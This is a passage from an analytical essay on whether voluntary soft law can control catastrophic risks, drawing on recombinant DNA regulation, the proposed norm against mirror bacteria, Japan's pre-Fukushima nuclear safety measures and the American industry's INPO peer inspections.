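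Cambridge's hard law therefore took most of its content from soft law. The scientists had worked out what precautions a careful laboratory should take, and the council made them mandatory, including for private companies, which NIH could not bind. The ordinance did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### What the relaxation of the rules proves

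Evidence soon accumulated that the original fears had been too great. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used turned out to colonise the human gut poorly. In the late 1970s NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria inside a P4 laboratory and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. NIH relaxed the Guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions or were exempt.

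The usual conclusion from the recombinant DNA episode is that soft law worked. Scientists warned of the risks early, and the rules were in place within two years. NIH then changed them as knowledge improved, a strong example of the flexibility that Marchant and Thierer praise. Kennedy's bill might have created a permanent regulator for a very small danger.

The recombinant DNA case is much weaker evidence that soft law can control a catastrophic risk. The feared epidemics never came, but they probably would not have come under looser rules either. If the fears had been correct, a single company or foreign laboratory outside NIH's reach could have caused harm that might have been impossible to undo, because nobody can recall a gene that has spread through wild bacteria. The case cannot show whether everyone would have followed the rules, because a violation would not have caused a disaster.

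The major revisions of those years also loosened the rules, which was easy because most researchers wanted the change. Bad results from the P4 laboratory would have been a harder test, because NIH would have had to tighten the rules after universities had built laboratories and companies had raised money. The history of recombinant DNA doesn't show how well a voluntary system would have coped with that.

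### What mirror bacteria are

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, so it could come only from a laboratory. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years.

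Some biologists used to look forward to creating mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota told The New York Times (2024) that a mirror cell would amount to "a second tree of life". She was the first author of the paper that warned against making one, and several of her co-authors had also held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal. Most of the group at first doubted the danger.

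Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules have reversed shapes, would probably escape many of these defences in people, animals and plants. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking mirror ones. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

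They argue that the harm would be irreversible because of its scale. Mirror bacteria that became established in soil, water and wild animals would keep evolving and reinfecting people and crops. Doctors might develop drugs that protected some patients, and plant breeders might develop some resistant crops, but nobody could treat every ecosystem. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author, told Noema for *The Doomsday Organism* that the bacteria would be in the environment "basically forever".

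Adamala and colleagues also do not trust containment, the solution biologists settled on at Asilomar. Accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. Scientists could design mirror bacteria that depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, or somebody might deliberately remove the dependence. The group therefore opposes creating mirror bacteria even with built-in safeguards.

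The warnings about mirror bacteria are predictions about an organism that nobody has seen. The biochemist Andrew Ellington, in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, doubts that mirror bacteria would survive well and questions the point of raising the alarm so early. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that computer simulations support the fear that few existing antibiotics would work, but that the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Some of the sugars that bodies use to tell their own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species.

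The 1970s scientists could settle much of their dispute by making the organisms they feared inside a P4 laboratory and giving them to mice. The same test on a mirror bacterium would require creating the organism that the rule is meant to prevent. Researchers can still study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has listed questions that such low-risk experiments could answer. Good results would ease concerns about infection but would provide less evidence about how a whole organism would fare in the wild.

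However, precaution requires giving up unusually little here. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues found few other benefits. The case therefore meets Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they would give up. Recombinant DNA would have fallen far short of that condition, since a permanent ban would have deprived the world of new medicines, including human insulin made by bacteria.

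### Who has called for restraint

Support for the warning spread quickly. The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 had looked for a way to restart research. When scientists met there again in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). Further conferences followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and the National University of Singapore planned another for autumn 2026.

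Official bodies have differed in how far they would go:

- **UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee** recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- **The World Health Organization** took a milder line in February 2026. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the benefits as few, but contains no call for a ban.
- **The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board** called for international action, such as a dedicated global forum, to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. It made the proposal in March 2026, in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*.

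These are all recommendations, and none of the three bodies can forbid an experiment. Funders have more direct power. Several in the United States have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is drafting more detailed recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. Its four leaders include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, so the group has links to Europe and China, two of the places where public money once supported this research.

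### Whether a voluntary norm can hold

The norm against creating mirror bacteria looks strong for now. Cuéllar and colleagues know of no researchers who are trying to create them. But nobody can make them yet, so most laboratories comply without giving anything up. The better evidence that the norm has an effect is that some scientists who were working towards mirror bacteria have stopped.

The cost of creating mirror bacteria also makes a moratorium easier to maintain. Cuéllar and colleagues expect them to be at least ten years away, but suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce them sooner. Few organisations could pay for that. Much of the early research depended on public funders, including the US National Science Foundation, which awarded about $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. If the largest funders refuse, a laboratory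 has few other sources of money.

This advantage will shrink if the technology becomes cheaper, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects. Suppose that each group able to make mirror bacteria has a 1 percent chance of breaking the norm in any year, independently of the others. The chance of a breach within ten years is about 26 percent with three such groups and about 87 percent with twenty. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a severe form of the weakest-link problem, since the norm weakens as more groups become able to break it, even if nobody becomes less responsible.

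Two of the scientists behind the 2024 warning accept this point, writing in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because once the technology exists it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined extremist group. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough. After she and her colleagues took them through scenarios such as the wide spread of synthetic biology or a new arms race, many judged the existing instruments too weak.

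A law would not stop a secret weapons programme by itself either. States have broken the treaty against biological weapons. The stronger argument for law concerns people who work in the open. If a company promised investors that its mirror bacteria were safely contained, its critics could only complain under a voluntary norm, but a regulator could refuse permission before the work began.

The people who decide also have interests of their own. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may want to protect research that would make mirror bacteria easier to create, while GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) points out that much of the effort to publicise the danger has come from foundations and networks concerned with human extinction. One of them, Open Philanthropy, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life, in 2019, according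 to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. These interests are not evidence that the biology is wrong, but they make independent reviews such as the German one more valuable.

### Which earlier steps to restrict

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that scientists should not make mirror bacteria, but they disagree about the research that might lead to it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that organises discussions of the risk, warned in late 2025 that other kinds of bioscience could accidentally make it possible to create these bacteria.

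Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would also consider monitoring purchases of some of the chemical ingredients. They want no new limits on making individual mirror molecules for medicine and research, and they think most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in a cell. Some scientists think research should stop at this point. Others want a mirror ribosome because it could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, without any living cell. Fady would prefer that nobody make one, but could accept it provided no one ever put it into an organism or a synthetic cell.

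The first serious test of the voluntary norm may therefore come well before anyone can build a mirror bacterium. Scientists and companies lose almost nothing by giving up the organism, but by giving up the ribosome they could lose a profitable way of making drugs. Marchant observes that companies follow guidelines most readily when they gain by it, which suggests that a voluntary limit would be weakest for mirror ribosomes. A condition like Fady's also needs someone able to check, years later, that every laboratory with a mirror ribosome has kept to it.

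### When law should follow

Cuéllar and colleagues propose starting with a code of conduct and commitments from scientists and funders to prepare for regulation. They think governments must eventually ensure that nobody can create mirror bacteria, but that the limits on enabling research are not yet clear enough to write down. The security organisation NTI wants funders to require a risk assessment with every relevant proposal, and international institutions to codify the norm. Researchers at RAND have considered a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention.

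Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, a Swiss foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, prefers a few narrow red lines to a sweeping global framework. Adam Day of the United Nations University warns against delay, arguing that governments often regulate a technology seriously only after markets have come to depend on it.

These positions are easier to reconcile if a ban on the organism can come before agreement about everything else. A law against creating mirror bacteria would stop no research known to be under way, and legislators could repeal it if experiments showed that the fears were mistaken, whereas a release of the bacteria would be irreversible. The defeat of the 1977 bills is a poor argument against such a law, because those bills would have regulated a large and useful field, much of which turned out to be safe.

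Rules on earlier steps are more like the 1977 bills. A badly drawn limit could block useful medicines, and legislators might be slow to correct it. There is a good case for starting with soft rules on these steps, provided that somebody decides in advance what would make them insufficient. Zakaria says that many people involved think it is too early to act. She wants governments and scientists to agree on what signs would show that it no longer is, and on who should watch for them. A working mirror ribosome is an obvious sign to choose, but once one exists, the companies using it will have a reason to argue that it is still too early.

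## Voluntary severe-accident measures in Japan before Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulators also began with soft rules and meant to extend them later. The rules dealt with severe accidents, which badly damage a reactor's core. Engineers design a plant to survive a chosen set of equipment failures and natural events, called its design basis. If something worse happens and cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material can escape. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, many countries prepared measures for severe accidents.

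### The 1992 decision

In Japan, binding law governed the design basis of reactors, and building one required a government permit. But in May 1992 the government's Nuclear Safety Commission decided that operators should prepare voluntarily for severe accidents, the worst kind, and in July the Ministry of International Trade and Industry asked the utilities to do so.

The commission thought the design rules already made reactors safe enough, so further measures would only reduce an already low risk. Hirano (2011), who worked on the measures, describes this reasoning in *The Circumstances of Severe Accident Measure Implementation and "The Residual Risk"*. One of the commission's panels had also argued in 1991 that staff would have to improvise in a real emergency, so the operators' expertise should shape the plans. This is the usual argument for flexibility, and it had some merit.

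The utilities acted on the request. Between 1994 and 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, installed vents to relieve pressure in the reactors' containment vessels. It also arranged for neighbouring reactors to share emergency generators. Hirano says that the Japanese programme at first compared well with those abroad.

### What the voluntary programme left out

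The programme covered only "internal" events, such as broken equipment and human error, and left out external events such as earthquakes and tsunamis. Backup systems protect a plant well only if they fail independently. If two generators each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, both will fail about once in 10,000 times, but a flood that reaches both rooms disables both generators. Borrowing power from a neighbouring reactor doesn't help if the same wave has hit that reactor too.

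In 1992 there was a technical excuse for leaving out earthquakes, because Japanese engineers had no established method for calculating how likely one was to damage a reactor core. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the working group on such calculations, intended to add external events at the plants' second ten-yearly safety reviews. He told the government's inquiry that the earthquake method was good enough to use by the early 2000s, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the inquiry's final report.

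The second step did not happen. In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), by then the main regulator, revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. NISA responded by making the ten-yearly reviews a legal requirement from October 2003, but it left the risk calculations within them voluntary and stopped evaluating those calculations. Hirano says work on widening the severe-accident measures then practically stopped. The soft arrangement had worked tolerably while officials read the results, but it weakened when a new law drew their attention elsewhere.

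Foreign events gave TEPCO several reasons to reconsider its safety measures. Flooding caused a loss of power at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, a Taiwanese plant lost all power in 2001, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), TEPCO admits that it studied the causes of such accidents but neglected their possible consequences. It feared extra costs and feared that admitting a danger would help opponents who were suing to cancel reactor permits.

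Thierer counts lawsuits among the pressures that make soft law work. In Japan, they discouraged voluntary improvement, because any new precaution could look like an admission that the plant had been unsafe. NISA's director general described a similar difficulty to the inquiry, saying it was hard for officials to discuss remaining risks with communities that had heard for years that their plant was safe.

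NISA began to consider binding severe-accident rules in 2010. The utilities lobbied through their federation to slow the process, and no rule was in place by March 2011.

### The estimate of 15.7 metres

Fukushima Daiichi's original permits were based on a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The method relied on historical tsunami records, and TEPCO's records for that coast covered about 400 years.

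Four centuries is a short period for judging how often rare earthquakes occur. After the disaster, government seismologists estimated that earthquakes like the one in 2011 recur there about every 600 years. If they struck at random at that rate, the chance of none in 400 years would be about 50 percent, and the chance of at least one during forty years of operation would be 6 percent. TEPCO acknowledges that nuclear designers generally ignore only events rarer than once in a million years.

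In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body warned that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO tested this possibility by taking the model of an 1896 earthquake and shifting its source south to the sea off Fukushima. It calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

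TEPCO considered a protective embankment, which would have cost tens of billions of yen, but decided the tsunami estimate was too uncertain to act on. In June 2009 it asked the civil engineers' society to study the question. A working group on countermeasures started only in August 2010, after the employee coordinating the issue worried that waiting for the society would cause further delay. On 3 March 2011 TEPCO was still asking the education ministry to soften a draft passage about a great earthquake and tsunami in 869.

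Arrow and Fisher showed that waiting for better information can be sensible, but TEPCO left the risk in place by postponing the precaution and keeping the reactors running while it waited. It also had cheaper options than an embankment, such as watertight battery rooms and spare power supplies, which TEPCO now says might have prevented the worst of the releases.

### March 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant's outside power lines, and the three reactors in operation shut down automatically. A shut-down reactor still produces heat, so it needs cooling. The tsunami arrived about fifty minutes after the earthquake and flooded emergency generators, switchgear and batteries. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power. Unit 3 still had battery power for a time, but eventually lost that too.

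TEPCO wrote its emergency manual assuming that operators could still read their instruments. During the Fukushima accident, they worked by torchlight with incomplete diagrams and used fire engines to pump in water, for which the company had no procedure. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings.

The government ordered 146,520 people to leave their homes, and 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications of the evacuation. Residents can now return to most of the evacuated area, so the harm was partly reversible. But some districts remain closed, and by the spring of 2025 engineers had removed less than a gram of the estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris.

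### What the inquiries blamed

The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) that severe-accident measures "should not be left to the operator's voluntary initiatives". It wanted regulators to set legal requirements where they judged them necessary.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up a separate commission with power to demand documents. Its report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), calls the disaster "manmade" and puts more weight on collusion. NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power and lacked the expertise to challenge the utilities. The commission describes this as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. In one case, officials told operators they did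 not need to plan for a complete loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

The commission also criticised the tsunami estimates. Power companies had been improperly involved in developing the civil engineers' method, and NISA accepted it without checking whether it was valid.

In its 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) emphasised a shared belief that a disaster on the scale of Fukushima was unthinkable. Operators assumed this, and neither regulators nor the government challenged them. The agency also found that Japan had divided responsibility among several bodies, so it was not always clear who was in charge.

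If the measures' voluntary status was the main problem, making them compulsory would largely solve it. But if the regulator was captured or everyone shared the same mistaken belief, a compulsory rule might have contained the same mistakes as the voluntary measures.

### Paying for the accident afterwards

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable without limit, whether or not it was careless, but it required TEPCO to have only 120 billion yen of financial cover for the site. In late 2023 the government put the cost of compensation, clean-up and decommissioning at 23.4 trillion yen, nearly 200 times as much. Despite its size, TEPCO was judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay what it owed. The state had to create a fund so that compensation payments could continue, and in 2012 it took control of TEPCO in return for 1 trillion yen of new capital.

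Attempts to hold individuals responsible also failed. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen (Fortune, 2022). Forty-eight shareholders had brought the case. Split equally, the sum would have been more than 3 trillion yen each, which no individual could pay.

The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) says the judges did not consider a tsunami of that size foreseeable. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, the newsletter of a Japanese anti-nuclear group.

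When a danger is rare and poorly understood, a test of foreseeability gives companies a reason not to investigate it. A company that investigates an alarming estimate and confirms it is more likely to lose a later court case than one that leaves the estimate unsettled and can argue that nobody really knew.

Evacuees also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in June 2022, by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered precautions, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the predicted tsunami. The actual tsunami was larger and came over a wider front, so it would probably have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge thought the government could also have required watertight buildings, which might have saved the plant.

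### Would a binding rule have done better?

The judges disagreed about what a binding order would have contained. There is good reason to doubt that NISA or the Nuclear Safety Commission would have written an adequate order.

The assumed tsunami height of 3.1 metres was part of the binding permits, so hard law failed first, and the voluntary measures then failed as a backup. The Japan Times (2012) reported that TEPCO wrote text for a commission report that justified taking no measures against a long loss of power. When the US regulator, the NRC, compared American and Japanese rules, it found no apparent Japanese guidance on tsunamis.

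NISA was also slow to enforce its own demands. In 2006 it told operators to check existing plants against new earthquake guidelines. The final report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO privately moved its own deadline to January 2016. By the time of the 2011 earthquake, TEPCO had added none of the necessary reinforcements to Units 1, 2 and 3, and NISA had allowed the delay.

The Diet's commission, however, found that the equipment that operators had installed voluntarily for severe accidents was less robust than the equipment the law required for normal operation. The comparison is useful because the same companies installed both under the same regulators. The utilities' long campaign against compulsory measures also suggests that they expected such measures to burden them.

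After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site to fire or explosion. TEPCO says the required actions closely resembled what its workers improvised in 2011, such as pumping water from fire engines and powering instruments from temporary batteries. It thinks preparing these actions in advance might have slowed the accident.

The American order required operators to be ready to cool the fuel after losing much of the plant, whatever the cause, so it did not depend on predicting a tsunami. A binding Japanese rule that copied the 1992 programme would have covered only internal events and done little more than the voluntary version. A rule requiring plants to withstand a total loss of power could have helped even though the estimates of wave height were wrong.

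### Mandatory rules since 2012

In June 2012 the Diet passed a law that replaced NISA and the commission with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The law made severe-accident measures compulsory and allowed the authority to apply new standards to existing plants (back-fitting). Detailed standards followed in July 2013, and each reactor had to pass a review against them before it could restart.

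The authority has been much stricter about deadlines than NISA was. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for finishing a backup facility against terrorist attacks.

A ten-year review of the accident, published by the International House of Japan (2026), criticizes the new system for "homework" regulation, in which operators aim to satisfy the regulator and assume that this makes them safe. Strict requirements can therefore reproduce some of the old complacency. They are also expensive.

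In May 2011, the prime minister asked Chubu Electric to shut down its Hamaoka nuclear plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, where scientists expect a great earthquake. He had no clear legal power to order the shutdown, but Chubu complied. A non-binding request was enough two months after the Fukushima meltdown, when the whole country was watching.

Chubu later applied to restart two of the reactors. It had to show the strongest shaking the site might experience, which determines how robust the plant must be. The company said it had simulated 20 earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), its staff instead picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others to make it look average.

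Suppose honest simulations give peak strengths from 800 to 1,200, with an average of 1,000. An engineer who would prefer 850 can run many simulations and keep 19 others between 800 and 900. A reviewer who sees only those 20 waves will find 850 representative.

Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, and the records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that they also found staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data. In September 2026 Chubu withdrew its applications to restart the Hamaoka units and announced that its president and chairman would resign. The regulator's staff have since put the case in the most serious of four categories, according to Japanese media cited in Zhang's (2026) Chinese-language report for Xinhua.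 Officials expect to penalise the company by the end of the year.

The rules that Chubu evaded were binding, and the authority had received some of the misleading data in 2019. So a regulator still depends on what operators tell it when a rule is compulsory. Making the rule compulsory may even increase the temptation to cheat, because a reactor that fails its review earns nothing.

Yet the false data exposed nobody outside the plant to an accident, because the reactors never restarted. TEPCO had kept its reactors running throughout the years it postponed its tsunami and earthquake work, so the public bore the risk of the delay. At Hamaoka the company had to wait for approval at its own cost. Prior approval therefore gave investigators time to discover the fraud, though it did not ensure that they would. The authority could make this kind of fraud harder by requiring a record of every simulation,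 or by choosing the conditions and running some simulations itself.

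## Peer inspection of American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

At Hamaoka the Japanese regulator depended on what the operator told it. American utilities had begun to deal with this problem in 1979 by inspecting one another. That March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. Little radioactive material escaped, but a presidential commission told the industry to change its attitude to safety and to police its own standards of excellence alongside strict government rules. Two months after that advice, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation.

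INPO is probably the best example of soft law working on a catastrophic risk. Its standards often go further than federal rules, and no court enforces them. Yet every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has always been a member. The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the reason in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Utilities believed that after another serious accident the public and the government would turn against all of them, whoever had caused it, so even well-run companies had good reason to worry about badly run ones.

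### How the inspections work

A full inspection takes five or six weeks, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which in 2011 studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks on the plant's data and two weeks at the site, where it also tests control-room crews on a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report takes up the remaining time. About a third of the inspectors are permanent INPO staff, and a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. INPO matches industry pay, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect, which government agencies often struggle to do.

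INPO's inspectors look at things that are hard to write into a regulation, such as whether supervisors correct careless work. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes, the fault critics find in Japan's "homework" regulation.

INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grade from the public so staff will speak frankly to inspectors. But once a year, INPO's president privately tells the utilities' chief executives the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, in front of everyone else. Around 2011, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4.

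Plants with top grades also pay less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that covers utilities against damage to their own plants. NEIL expects its customers to belong to INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. When the oil spill commission reported, no operator had tried to do without INPO, and one that left would probably have lost its insurance.

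The last resort is the federal regulator, the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down. If INPO discovers that an operator has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out, according to INPO's section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO can also suspend a member, though as of 2007 it had never needed to.

INPO has since made inspections lighter for plants that perform well. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with shorter visits, which have a basic team of four, and its analysts watch every plant's data in between. This saves good plants a lot of trouble, but it depends on the data showing when one is getting worse.

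### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power took place at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a director of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The letter is now in the NRC's public files.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the chief executive that supervision was weak. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a grade of 5. It ran for another 15 months, although by 2011 a 5 would trigger a shutdown. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and INPO sent a team to check on progress. The NRC was also critical, and its chairman raised the matter with the chief executive in November 1986. The company promised improvements, and after an inspection that autumn INPO raised the grade from 5 to 4.

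In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers tried to get managers to deal with the operators' conduct and, when that failed, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would protect the public, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). One witness later described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

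The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter credits the engineers with the decisive role. INPO had much more influence after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators, while INPO blamed head office. A panel from other utilities criticised the company's recovery plan, and INPO gave the plant another rating of 5. Pate then asked the company to show his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989, after a shutdown that had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

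INPO had warned of weak supervision 27 months before the NRC acted, which is strong evidence that peer inspectors can detect problems early. But the company could tolerate even the lowest grade while the plant was running. Once the NRC had closed the plant, the company needed permission to reopen it and could no longer ignore INPO's opinion.

### Safety trends and their causes

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced, and it shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen by a factor of seven. A similar measure of output was above 93 percent at the end of 2024, although automatic shutdowns rose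 temporarily in late 2023 and early 2024.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is limited evidence of safety. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 1 percent. At 1 in 5,000 it would be 41 percent, and at 1 in 50,000 it would be 91 percent. The record therefore makes a risk as high as 1 in 1,000 very unlikely, but it is too short to show which of the other two figures is closer to the truth.

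It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Utilities also had a commercial motive, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Since every operator belongs to INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members.

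The secrecy of INPO's data makes independent study even harder. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events" by 2030. It regards these as precursors of more serious events. In January 2025 it wrote that this goal was proving difficult. A year later, an INPO executive told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten its targets every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders can't easily check them.

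In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the water in. INPO's 2007 report says that such leaks had caused notable problems at American plants since the early 1980s, but INPO didn't start special inspections for them until 2003. The report attributes the damage to Davis-Besse's weak safety culture, which peer inspectors ought to notice. INPO then had managers at every American plant study the case.

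The NRC had also missed the corrosion, and had let the company postpone an inspection by several weeks. A stricter regulator might have caught it, but the case is a poor argument for relying on the regulator alone. It does suggest that peer inspectors, who have spent their careers in the same industry as the plant's staff, may regard the same warning signs as normal.

### The chemical industry's weaker version

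In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30 percent in 1980, and most did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The industry had developed the idea in Canada a few years earlier.

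Chemical companies, like utilities, shared a reputation, but their arrangements were much looser.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American reactor operator (27 in 2007, 22 now) | About 180 chemical firms |
| Standards | Detailed objectives for how well a plant performs | Over 100 management practices, with targets that each firm set for itself |
| Who checks | INPO staff and people from other companies | The firm itself |
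| Consequences of failure | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Pressure from other executives, and expulsion in theory |

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the chemical industry's Responsible Care program to test two theories. Some scholars thought that shame, shared values and the exchange of good ideas could make firms comply without formal penalties. Others predicted that dirty firms would join to look respectable, and that members would adopt the codes on paper without making the effort to follow them. A board member of the industry's trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

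King and Lenox compared members with chemical firms outside the association to see which firms had joined and whether joining had changed their behaviour. Members improved their environmental performance no faster than non-members, and apparently more slowly. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Their study is only indirect evidence about the risk of another Bhopal, since a firm can reduce everyday pollution and still neglect the risk of a rare disaster, or do the reverse.

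The industry eventually tightened the programme. In 2002 one of its representatives told Duke University's student newspaper that the association had replaced the old codes and now required outside verification of a new security programme (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report said the research had directly helped to improve Responsible Care. This supports the claim that people can correct soft rules after a failure, though in this case it took more than a decade.

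### Why INPO is hard to copy

INPO has so few members that their chief executives can fit in one room, so everyone knows whose plant is failing. But a small membership alone does not make self-regulation work. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Japan also had few utilities, and before Fukushima they used their association to delay safety rules.

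Peer inspection also depends on the plants being similar. An engineer from one reactor can judge how well another is run, and a grade of 3 means much the same everywhere. Offshore drilling has far more companies and more varied equipment, and its executives worry about revealing proprietary techniques, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Scientific American's *Safety First* reports that an oil industry version of INPO might also need an exemption from competition law.

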